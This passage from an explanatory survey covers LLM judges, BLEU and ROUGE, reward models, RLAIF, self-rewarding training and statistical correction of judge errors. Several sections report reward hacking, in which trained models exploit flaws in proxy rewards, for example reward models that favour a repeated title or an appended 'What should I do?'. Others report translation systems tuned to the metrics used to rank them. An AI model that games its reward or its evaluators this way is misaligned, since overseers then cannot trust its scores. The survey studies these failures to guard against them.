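Here p is the judge's average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between the errors of different votes. When ρ is near 1, the judge gets each question right either almost every time or almost never, so asking again barely helps. The MiniMax judges had a ρ of about 0.7 on LLMBar. With that correlation, five votes would raise the 70% judge's accuracy to only 70.6%.

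For the Qwen3 judges, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97. Five votes from the smallest judge raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Yang and colleagues' formula predicted jury accuracy with a median error of 0.8 percentage points on LLMBar, compared with 7.8 for a formula that assumes independence.

Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, so models from different families evidently share some mistakes. Such panels can still be useful. DeShong and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of small judges from different families tracked human ratings better than one large judge.

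Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds, which produced the largest gains in the audit. When Qwen3-4B debated GLM-5.1, a stronger judge from outside the main eight, their accuracy rose 24 points between the first round and the final verdict, to 89.7%. GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the debate brought the pair up to about the level of its better member, at several times the cost. The gain is also uncertain, because the software recorded unreadable first-round answers as votes for A and did not count them.

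On questions with a correct answer, giving the judge a reference answer has a larger measured benefit. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to mathematics questions in 20 test cases. It failed on 14 with the default prompt, on six when it reasoned step by step first, and on three when it saw a reference answer it had worked out separately beforehand. The sample is small, but a drop from 14 failures to three is unlikely to be due to chance.

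The judge then depends on the reference, as BLEU does. Kim and colleagues cite research in which LLM judges of translation relied too heavily on the reference and too little on the source. In the WMT data they examined from 2022 to 2024, between 19% and 87% of the reference passages contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair.

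## Training experiments that use a metric or an LLM as the reward

When a metric's score is used as the training reward, the model learns to write more of whatever scores well, including text that exploits the metric's errors. A metric that ranks existing systems correctly can therefore still fail as a training reward. Before LLMs, training on BLEU and ROUGE raised the scores with little benefit to readers. Rewards learned from the preferences of humans or another model work better, but they also fail if a model is optimized for them too strongly. In 2025, however, models trained with BLEU as the reward learned to follow instructions about as well as models trained with a learned reward, given good references.

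### BLEU and ROUGE as targets

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), researchers first trained a model to predict the next word of human translations. They then switched to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own translations and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward was each sentence's BLEU score. Reinforcement learning raised the average test score for English–French from 38.95 to 39.92. For English–German, a gain of 0.4 points on the development data disappeared on the test set.

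The researchers then combined eight models and had people rate 500 English–French translations from 0 to 6.

| Translation | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before training on BLEU | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after training on BLEU | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

Moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the rating by 0.59. At that rate, the next 0.81 BLEU points should have added about 0.14 to the rating, but the rating fell slightly. The researchers suggested that the sample was small, that the BLEU gain was too small for raters to notice, or that BLEU didn't match what raters cared about. The second explanation is plausible because, in the WMT25 analysis, a difference had to reach 3.0 BLEU points to be reliable. The experiment doesn't prove that the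 extra training was useless, but Google's researchers were doubtful enough to leave it out of their experiments on production data.

ROUGE had a similar problem. Reinforcement learning rewards individual outputs, so how well a metric agrees with people on each summary matters more than the high system-level correlations Lin had reported. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compared ROUGE with human judgements of 2,500 summaries and found that ROUGE could hardly identify the ones people liked. Summarisers trained on a reward learned from human ratings got significantly higher ratings than the best earlier systems.

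Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared the two kinds of reward directly. People chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. It gives each summary a score r, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that people prefer A to B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

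Scores of 1.5 and 0.5, for example, give a probability of 0.73. Training adjusts the scores to raise the probability of the choices people made.

A simple way to optimise any metric is to generate n outputs and keep the one that scores highest, which is called best-of-n sampling. Stiennon and colleagues did this with up to 2,048 summaries per post. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, when they selected summaries by ROUGE than when they used a reward model. A summariser with 1.3 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on the reward model, beat the human-written reference 61% of the time. A model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate references did so 43% of the time.

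ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched human preferences on about 57% of pairs of summaries from the model that imitated references, but on only 50% of pairs from the model trained on human feedback, which is no better than guessing. Part of the drop came from harder comparisons, since agreement between two people also fell, from 71% to 60%. But the reward model still matched human preferences 62% of the time.

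The reward models had faults that training could exploit. The smaller one usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even if the post was a funny story that didn't ask for advice. The larger one mostly avoided that mistake, but about 42% of the time it scored a post's title higher when the title was written twice.

### How overoptimisation works

Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy so far that its score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they optimised several summarisers to different degrees against an early reward model and had people compare the results with the reference summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but more made them worse, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

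*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because tracing the whole curve with people would be very expensive. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, optimised against the proxies, and measured how the gold score changed.

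They measured the amount of optimisation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the new model's behaviour has moved from the original's:

KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the new model's outputs y

Here π₀(y) is the original model's probability of writing y and π(y) is the new model's. The KL divergence is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n, and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

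Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation then reduces it. The next table uses the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
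| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, the answer the proxy scores highest out of 60,000 is worse, on average, than the one it scores highest out of ten. The real curves varied with the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Overoptimisation was no worse when the model being trained was larger, since gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

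A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues used the reward

reward = r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the β in the curves. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

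The proxy's score keeps rising after actual quality peaks, so developers need to check quality regularly with a separate measure, such as fresh human ratings.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4 win rates replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

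More human comparisons help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and found that performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that training may use up. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation stops helping and only more data raises the limit. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M, which raises the limit by about 41%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments.

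Both studies used a model in place of people, so they show how reliable a proxy is when its training labels perfectly match the standard it is tested against. Human labels also contain mistakes and disagreements.

### Replacing human feedback with a model's

If human comparisons are the bottleneck, an LLM can supply them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, did this at Anthropic to make an assistant less harmful. People labelled no answers as harmful or harmless. They wrote around ten principles, called a constitution, and a model applied them. The method has six steps:

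1. Critique. An assistant trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request. In one example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. A prompt then tells the assistant to identify what was harmful about its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
2. Revision. The assistant rewrites its answer, this time advising against the hack. It can repeat both steps several times, with a principle drawn at random each time.
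3. Supervised training. A pretrained model learns to imitate the final revisions.
4. Preference labels. The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a model chooses the one that fits a principle better.
5. Preference model. A reward model learns from these labels, mixed with human labels for helpfulness.
6. Reinforcement learning. The model from step 3 trains on the reward model's scores.

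Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful earlier assistants trained on human feedback. The human feedback had also been a flawed proxy, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The earlier assistants therefore learned to be evasive and sometimes stayed that way for the rest of a conversation. In the new comparison, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. This was reasonable, but it favoured an assistant trained to explain its refusals.

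Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a more controlled comparison between reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and from human feedback (RLHF). They used the same pairs of answers for both and changed only who labelled them. The AI labeller, a large version of Google's PaLM 2, reasoned about the two answers and then gave a probability that each was better. It judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results to cancel out order effects. If an answer got 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other, the reward model learned to predict 0.6 instead of a simple win.

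Human raters then compared the trained models with each other and with the supervised model that training had started from.

| Comparison | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against supervised model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against supervised model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| Direct AI scores against supervised model | 74% | 66% |

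No difference between AI and human feedback in these comparisons was statistically significant. In a separate harmlessness test, raters judged 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% before either kind of feedback. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

Both kinds of feedback made answers longer, which could have swayed the raters. The advantage over the supervised model remained after correcting for length. But on another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither method showed a meaningful improvement after the same correction.

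The last row of the table is for a version with no reward model. Instead, a small PaLM 2 scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, using a weighted average of the possible scores as G-Eval does. This avoids a weakness of reward models, which learn from the original model's outputs and become less reliable as training changes how the model writes. Raters preferred this version's summaries 60% of the time over those from a version that used a reward model trained on the same small model's feedback.

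### Models that score their own answers

On helpful dialogue, the small PaLM 2 that gave the scores was identical to the model at the start of training, so the model improved by learning from its own judgements. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) bases its whole method on this approach. In each round, the model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and then trains with DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers. The next round uses the updated model to write and score the answers.

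*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces the judging prompt, under which an answer can earn up to five points. It earns one for being relevant, another for addressing a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering the question's basic elements usefully. After three rounds, Yuan and colleagues' version of Llama 2 beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. They also found that the model had become a better judge. But longer answers raise win rates on AlpacaEval, so the leaderboard result alone can't show how much better the answers were for readers.

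A model can't reliably reward correct proofs if it can't tell them from incorrect ones. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that self-rewarding methods had done poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of a solution.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler reward, the log-probability that the model gives to its own answer. For an answer of N tokens, this is −N times the logarithm of the answer's perplexity, so the model in effect trains on a version of perplexity. If training succeeds exactly and a scaling constant is 1, each round squares the ratio of two answers' probabilities.

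Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 60% and the wrong one 40%, a ratio of 1.5. One round of training raises the ratio to 2.25 and the correct answer's probability to 69%. After three rounds, the probability is 96%. But if the model starts at 40% for the correct answer, three rounds reduce that to 4%. This kind of training makes a model more consistent, which helps on questions it already tends to get right and hurts on the others.

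Stiennon and colleagues' results are another reason for caution about this reward. In pairs written by the model trained on human feedback, the log-probability from their supervised models agreed with people about which text was better at most 50% of the time.

### Rubrics and judges as rewards

Since 2025, researchers have used rubric scores as rewards for tasks with no single right answer. A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and each answer's reward r is compared with the group's average:

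advantage = (r − average of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Take the rubric for the tactful email about the moved meeting, which gives 5 points for the new day and 3 for an apology, and subtracts 4 for describing the chair's illness. The model writes four emails, all with the correct day:

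| Email | Rubric score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Apologises, doesn't mention the illness | 1.000 | 1.4 |
| No apology, doesn't mention the illness | 0.625 | 0.2 |
| Apologises, describes the illness | 0.500 | −0.2 |
| No apology, describes the illness | 0.125 | −1.4 |

Training pushes the model towards the first email. Once all four emails meet every criterion, their advantages are zero and the rubric provides no further training signal, even if one email is warm and another is curt. If the judge accepts "sorry, but deal with it" as an apology, the model can learn to write that. A judge's mistakes matter more in training than in evaluation because the model can learn to produce the answers that cause them.

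One way to limit the damage is to combine the judge's score with a result that a program can check. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict prison sentences in Chinese criminal cases. A program can check each prediction against the sentence on record, but a model can guess correctly for the wrong reasons. In one case, a man confessed to a fraud of 50,000 yuan and repaid the victim. Justifying the correct prediction of three years requires knowing that the provincial guidelines classify this amount as "huge" and that confession and repayment can reduce the sentence.

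The model therefore has to list the factors that affect the sentence before predicting it. An LLM judge scores the list, and the total reward is

R = (1 − λ) × O + λ × P

where O is 1 if the predicted sentence falls in the correct range and 0 if it doesn't, P is the judge's score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the judge's share. If λ is below 0.5, even a perfect list with the wrong sentence (R = λ) earns less than a useless list with the right one (R = 1 − λ). The model then can't gain by impressing the judge at the expense of the correct sentence, although it can still learn to write lists that merely look good to the judge.

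Before training, Qwen3-8B picked the right one of ten ranges in only 21% to 23% of cases when it reasoned step by step. Chen and colleagues found that their full system improved accuracy on two collections of cases, but it also looks up statutes, precedents and sentencing guidelines, so the improvement can't be credited to the judge's reward alone.

### When BLEU works as a reward

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU as a reward for open-ended chat, with surprisingly good results, though few researchers would have chosen it after the experiments of 2016 and 2020.

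Chang and colleagues first checked BLEU against users' votes on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties. These prompts have no reference answers, so the researchers had LLMs write some. With five references per prompt, the answer with the higher BLEU score was the one the user preferred 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer matched the user's vote 65.1% of the time. A strong reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 76.7%, and the paper gives both 75.6% and 77.6% for one with 27 billion.

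With a single reference, agreement depended on its source. References from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, while references from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, worse than always picking the longer answer. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, gave only 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers. Most word sequences in a long reference match neither answer, so comparing the two BLEU scores is a poor way to tell which answer is better.

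One prompt asks for the world population in 2000, stated in both Ukrainian and English. The better answer shares the language labels and the figure 6.1 with the reference, which raises its BLEU score. Word overlap can therefore reflect whether an answer is correct and in the requested format. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where the same result can be written in many ways.

Chang and colleagues selected 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, with existing reference answers, just under half of them written by people. They kept the 5,000 prompts on which the untrained model scored lowest on BLEU and trained three models on them with GRPO. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, all judged by GPT-4.1 mini. The Llama model had already gone through one round of supervised training, because it could barely handle chat prompts without it.

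| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model (8B) | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitating the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitating the references, same number of steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developers' own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

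The BLEU reward performed close to the reward model on two of the three models and clearly worse on Qwen2.5-3B. A fast implementation of BLEU takes about a fiftieth of the reward model's computing time. Random rewards barely helped the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains came from BLEU and not simply from more training.

Models trained to imitate the same references for the same number of steps did at least about as well as models trained on BLEU, and clearly better on Qwen2.5-3B. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between such different methods is completely fair. Still, much of the benefit of training on BLEU seems to come from having good references, and BLEU is one of several ways to learn from them.

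Two of the paper's authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the two Qwen2.5-7B models, without knowing which model had written which answer. The first annotator rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the second did so in 52.5%. Both figures include ties, so if the second annotator called more than 5% of the pairs a tie, that annotator preferred the answer from the model trained with the reward model more often than the BLEU-trained model's.

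The BLEU-trained model also scored highest on two of three tests of factual accuracy and practically tied for first on the third. The scoring program splits an answer into claims and searches the web for support. When asked the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model named someone it wrongly described as still alive, gave an incorrect birth date, and added that she had lived through both world wars and the Great Depression. The program counted most of this padding as supported claims, so a higher score doesn't always mean a more useful answer.

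### Why it worked this time

Chang and colleagues credit stronger base models, better references and better training algorithms. The starting point probably mattered too. Google's 2016 system had already learned from millions of human translations, so it had little to gain from resembling them more closely. An untrained Qwen model, by contrast, answered a request for newspaper headlines with unrelated code and a fragment of Korean. Almost any step towards a sensible reference would improve a model like that, much as it did the weak translation systems of 2002.

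The effect of prompt choice supports this explanation. Training Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts where it initially scored worst on BLEU raised its benchmark average to 45.3. Training on randomly chosen prompts raised the average to 40.7, and training on prompts where the model's answers already resembled the references lowered it slightly, to 33.4.

The results also depended heavily on who wrote the references. The next table is for Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the 1,000 hardest prompts.

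| Source of references | Benchmark average after training |
|---|---|
| Original mix of human and model answers | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

References written by a stronger model don't always work better for training. Those from Llama 3.1 8B were almost as useful as Claude's, while Gemini's produced no real improvement. Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens, but the model being trained could write at most 512, so BLEU's brevity penalty would have lowered the score of even a perfect start to a typical reference. Developers who use BLEU as a reward need references that are both good and of a length the model can match.

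These experiments don't show how BLEU behaves under heavy optimisation. Each of the main runs lasted 1,250 steps, and the run on 5,000 prompts ended slightly below the one on 1,000. Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that a weak proxy can look good early on and still peak at a low level. BLEU may be an inexpensive way to turn an untrained model into a passable assistant, but these experiments give no evidence that it can improve a good one.

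### Translation systems tuned to a metric

Developers of translation systems now train on learned metrics, or use them to pick the best of many candidate translations, much more often than they train on BLEU. Using metrics this way distorts evaluations that rely on the same metrics, as COMET-22's results at WMT25 showed. The table compares agreement with human judgments across all systems and across only the systems that Lavie and colleagues thought very unlikely to have been tuned on a metric. Those were mostly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services.

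| Auto-rater | All systems (SPA) | Without metric-tuned systems (SPA) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 |

Without the tuned systems, agreement with people rose for the learned metrics and stayed almost the same for BLEU, chrF and GPT-4.1. Removing those systems also changed the mix in other ways, but a general change in difficulty should have affected BLEU too. The largest rise in the table is for Sentinel-cand, which uses neither the source nor the reference. This suggests the tuned systems had learned a style that metrics trained on WMT ratings score highly, whether or not the translation is accurate.

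Tuning to a metric can also affect which systems people evaluate. WMT25 had too many entries for human raters to assess them all, so the organisers chose about 18 systems per language pair using an automatic ranking, based for most languages on three learned metrics and two LLM judges. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that some developers had optimised for these metrics, which can inflate their systems' scores.

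The ranking for English–Egyptian Arabic shows how far metrics and LLM judges can differ. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro came eighth. All three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher than Gemini, including XCOMET (0.388 against 0.267). Both LLM judges scored Gemini higher, including GPT-4.1 (84.5 points against 75.0). Tuning on learned metrics would produce this pattern, but so could a real difference in what metrics and judges measure, and Kocmi and colleagues don't identify the tuned systems.

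Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. Switching to an LLM judge helps only if developers don't use that judge in training. Kocmi and colleagues included LLM judges partly to reduce the bias towards tuned systems, but found that some teams had already used the same judging method as a reward.

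## What statistical theory says a proxy can and cannot do

Every metric and judge so far makes mistakes. Statistics can't prevent these mistakes, but it can show how they distort a system's score and how many human labels it takes to correct the distortion. Epidemiologists worked on the same problem decades ago, when they had to estimate how common a disease was from a screening test that missed some patients and flagged some healthy people.

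### How a judge's errors change a pass rate

Suppose a judge passes or fails each answer. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If a share θ of a model's answers are good, then

observed pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts good answers that pass, and the second counts bad answers that pass by mistake. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, a model with 50% good answers gets an observed rate of 0.45 + 0.10, or 55%. A model with 60% good answers gets 0.54 + 0.08, or 62%. The better model is still ahead, but its lead has shrunk from 10 points to 7. In general,

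observed gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call the expression in brackets Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes answers at random. In the customer-service test against a known correct database, GPT-4.1 mini passed 98.5% of the successful conversations and 92.3% of the failed ones, so its J was about 0.06. If those error rates held for two agents whose true success rates were 10 points apart, the judge's scores would differ by about 0.6 points.

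Solving the first equation for θ gives the corrected estimate:

θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the weaker model, this is (0.55 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or 50%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for disease screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The formula requires sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1. Without the correction, the judge in this example overrates any model with fewer than two-thirds good answers and underrates any model with more.

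The evaluator has to estimate both error rates from answers that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. If people label 100 good and 100 bad answers from the weaker model, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected pass rate is about ±7.0 points, even with unlimited judge verdicts. Labelling 200 randomly chosen answers and ignoring the judge would give an interval of ±6.9 points, so this judge saves no human work.

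Lee and colleagues found the same problem when they tested seven real judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons. None gave a more precise corrected estimate than the human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier task for judges, even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough to help. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both to improve the estimate, even in the most favourable case, when half the answers are good.

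### When the errors differ between models

Now suppose the weaker model's mistakes are unusually fluent, so the judge's specificity falls to 0.6 for that model only. The weaker model's observed pass rate becomes 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 65%. The better model still gets 62%, so the ranking flips. This can happen when the judge's error rates differ between models, whereas equal error rates shrink the gaps between them.

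Applying the correction with the original error rates makes the reversal worse. Dividing by J, which is 0.7 here, widens the false gap from 3 points to 4.3, giving the weaker model 64% and the better one 60%. A judge with a lower J would widen the gap further.

Exact match can reverse a ranking in the same way, as it did with InstructGPT and the older system DPR on factual questions. If it accepted no wrong answers, its sensitivity, judged against the human verdicts, was 0.18 for InstructGPT and 0.78 for DPR. That difference was large enough to put DPR far ahead, even though it was the worse system.

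*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows an LLM judge doing this on MMLU-Pro, a test whose answer key gives each model's true accuracy. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen2.5 7B's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
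| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates turned a true lead of 5 points into an apparent deficit of 33. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Fiedler advises evaluators to measure J for each model before comparing them. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the difference between the two values of J could have been due to chance.

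Better models can be especially hard to rank if the judge answers each question itself and marks matching answers correct. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 yes/no questions right. A model that gets those 80 and 10 of the other 20 right matches the judge on 90, because both give the same wrong answer to the remaining 10. A perfect model matches the judge on only 80, so it ranks lower. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal occurs whenever the models correctly answer every question the judge does and more. They also had Llama 3 70B judge the top ten models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama's own accuracy was 79%, and the resulting ranking was far from the correct one.

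A high agreement rate does little to guarantee that a judge ranks models correctly. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with the truth on a share r of answers, its score for a model can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. At 85% agreement, the figure usually cited for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, the judge is certain to rank two models correctly only if they are more than 30 points apart. That is the worst case, but developers often compare models that differ by two or three points.

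A larger test set doesn't fix the problem either. In the MT-Bench data, Claude v1's answers appeared second far more often than first, while the reverse was true of LLaMA-13B's. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a judge's preference for one position therefore affects the two models differently, and that collecting more comparisons in the same way doesn't change this. Changing the judge can also change the winner. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five judges split their first-place rankings on MT-Bench among three models.

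### Correcting many judge scores with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a large number of judge scores with a small random sample that people have also scored. The estimate is

λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled answers) + average over the labelled answers of (human score − λ × judge's score)

The weight λ sets how much the judge's ratings affect the estimate. Suppose the judge passes 55% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On another 200 answers, people pass 49% and the judge passes 56%. The judge's pass rate is 7 points too high on the answers that people checked, so with λ at 1, the evaluator subtracts 7 points from 55% and estimates 48%. With λ at 0, the estimate is the human figure, 49%.

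Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, because the formula adds the judge's average once and subtracts it once, so its bias cancels out. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. With the best λ and plenty of judge scores,

share of human labels saved = (correlation between judge and human scores)²

For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and a model with 50% good answers, the squared correlation is 0.49. With PPI, the 200 human labels give an interval of about ±4.9 points, compared with ±6.9 by themselves. PPI does better here than the sensitivity and specificity formula because it also uses the human labels as direct evidence about the model. If the judge is useless, the best λ is close to 0, so PPI does little worse than the human labels alone.

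However, the labels have to come from the model under evaluation. Lee and colleagues point out that PPI becomes biased if the labelled answers have a different true pass rate from the rest, while the older formula stays unbiased as long as the judge's error rates don't change. A team that reuses last year's labels on a new model therefore has to assume that the judge's error rates are the same for both models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) relaxes this assumption by including the error rates in the estimate and letting them vary between groups of outputs.

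PPI also did best in Fiedler's tests with Mistral Large. In mathematics, it estimated a difference of −0.9 points, with an interval that included the true value of +0.3. In biology, it was the only method compared that put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead at +14.9 points, and its interval, +5.9 to +23.7, narrowly excluded the true value.

### Which metrics save the most annotation

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies PPI to six sets of WMT translations from 2022 to 2024. To compare two systems, it replaces each score in the formula with the difference between the systems' scores on the same source text. It simulates having human ratings for only 20 to 200 texts and automatic scores alone for 800 others, then checks the results against the full set of ratings.

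Used alone, the LLM judge GEMBA gave very narrow 95% intervals that contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With prediction-powered inference (PPI), the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone. BLEU also narrowed the intervals, but MetricX narrowed them much more.

Gao and colleagues propose ranking metrics by the share of annotation they save. They estimate this share by squaring the correlation between human and automatic score differences for each pair of systems, then averaging over all pairs. A metric that ranks systems well when its scores are averaged doesn't necessarily save much annotation. Their ranking of metrics resembled rankings based on single translations more than rankings based on whole systems. Because the correlation is squared, its sign doesn't matter, so even a metric that consistently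 gives worse translations higher scores can save annotation once people have measured how its scores relate to human scores.

The savings can be small. Across all the metrics in the six datasets, the correlation averaged between 0.17 and 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 saves only about 6% of the labels. Dorner and colleagues cite an early version of the method, from 2018, that made human labels go only about 10% further with the automatic metrics of the time.

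The design of the human evaluation can matter more than the choice of metric. Using different source texts for the two systems, rather than the same ones, raised the variance of the human-only estimate by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. The number of labels also matters. In simulations with only 20 labels, the standard PPI test found a difference between equally good systems up to 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which compares the result with those obtained by randomly swapping the two systems' scores, stayed close to 5%.

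### Why a judge often can't save more than half the labels

Dorner and colleagues proved that when a judge is no more accurate at grading answers than the evaluated model is at producing them, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited judge scores. This limit holds if the judge grades at least half of the answers correctly.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades those answers with 90% accuracy. The judge makes ten mistakes. If it catches all ten wrong answers, its mistakes must all be correct answers that it rejected, so half of its 20 rejections are wrong. For each wrong answer it misses, it rejects one fewer wrong answer and one fewer correct answer, so at most half of its rejections can be right.

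The squared correlation, which sets the saving, is the product of two differences:

- the share of rejected answers that are wrong, minus the share of accepted answers that are wrong
- the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, minus the share of correct answers that it rejects.

At most half of the rejections are right, so the first difference can't be more than 0.5. The second can't be more than 1. In the example they are 0.5 and 0.89, so the judge saves at most 44% of the labels. A judge that accepts everything could also be right 90% of the time, but it would save no labels.

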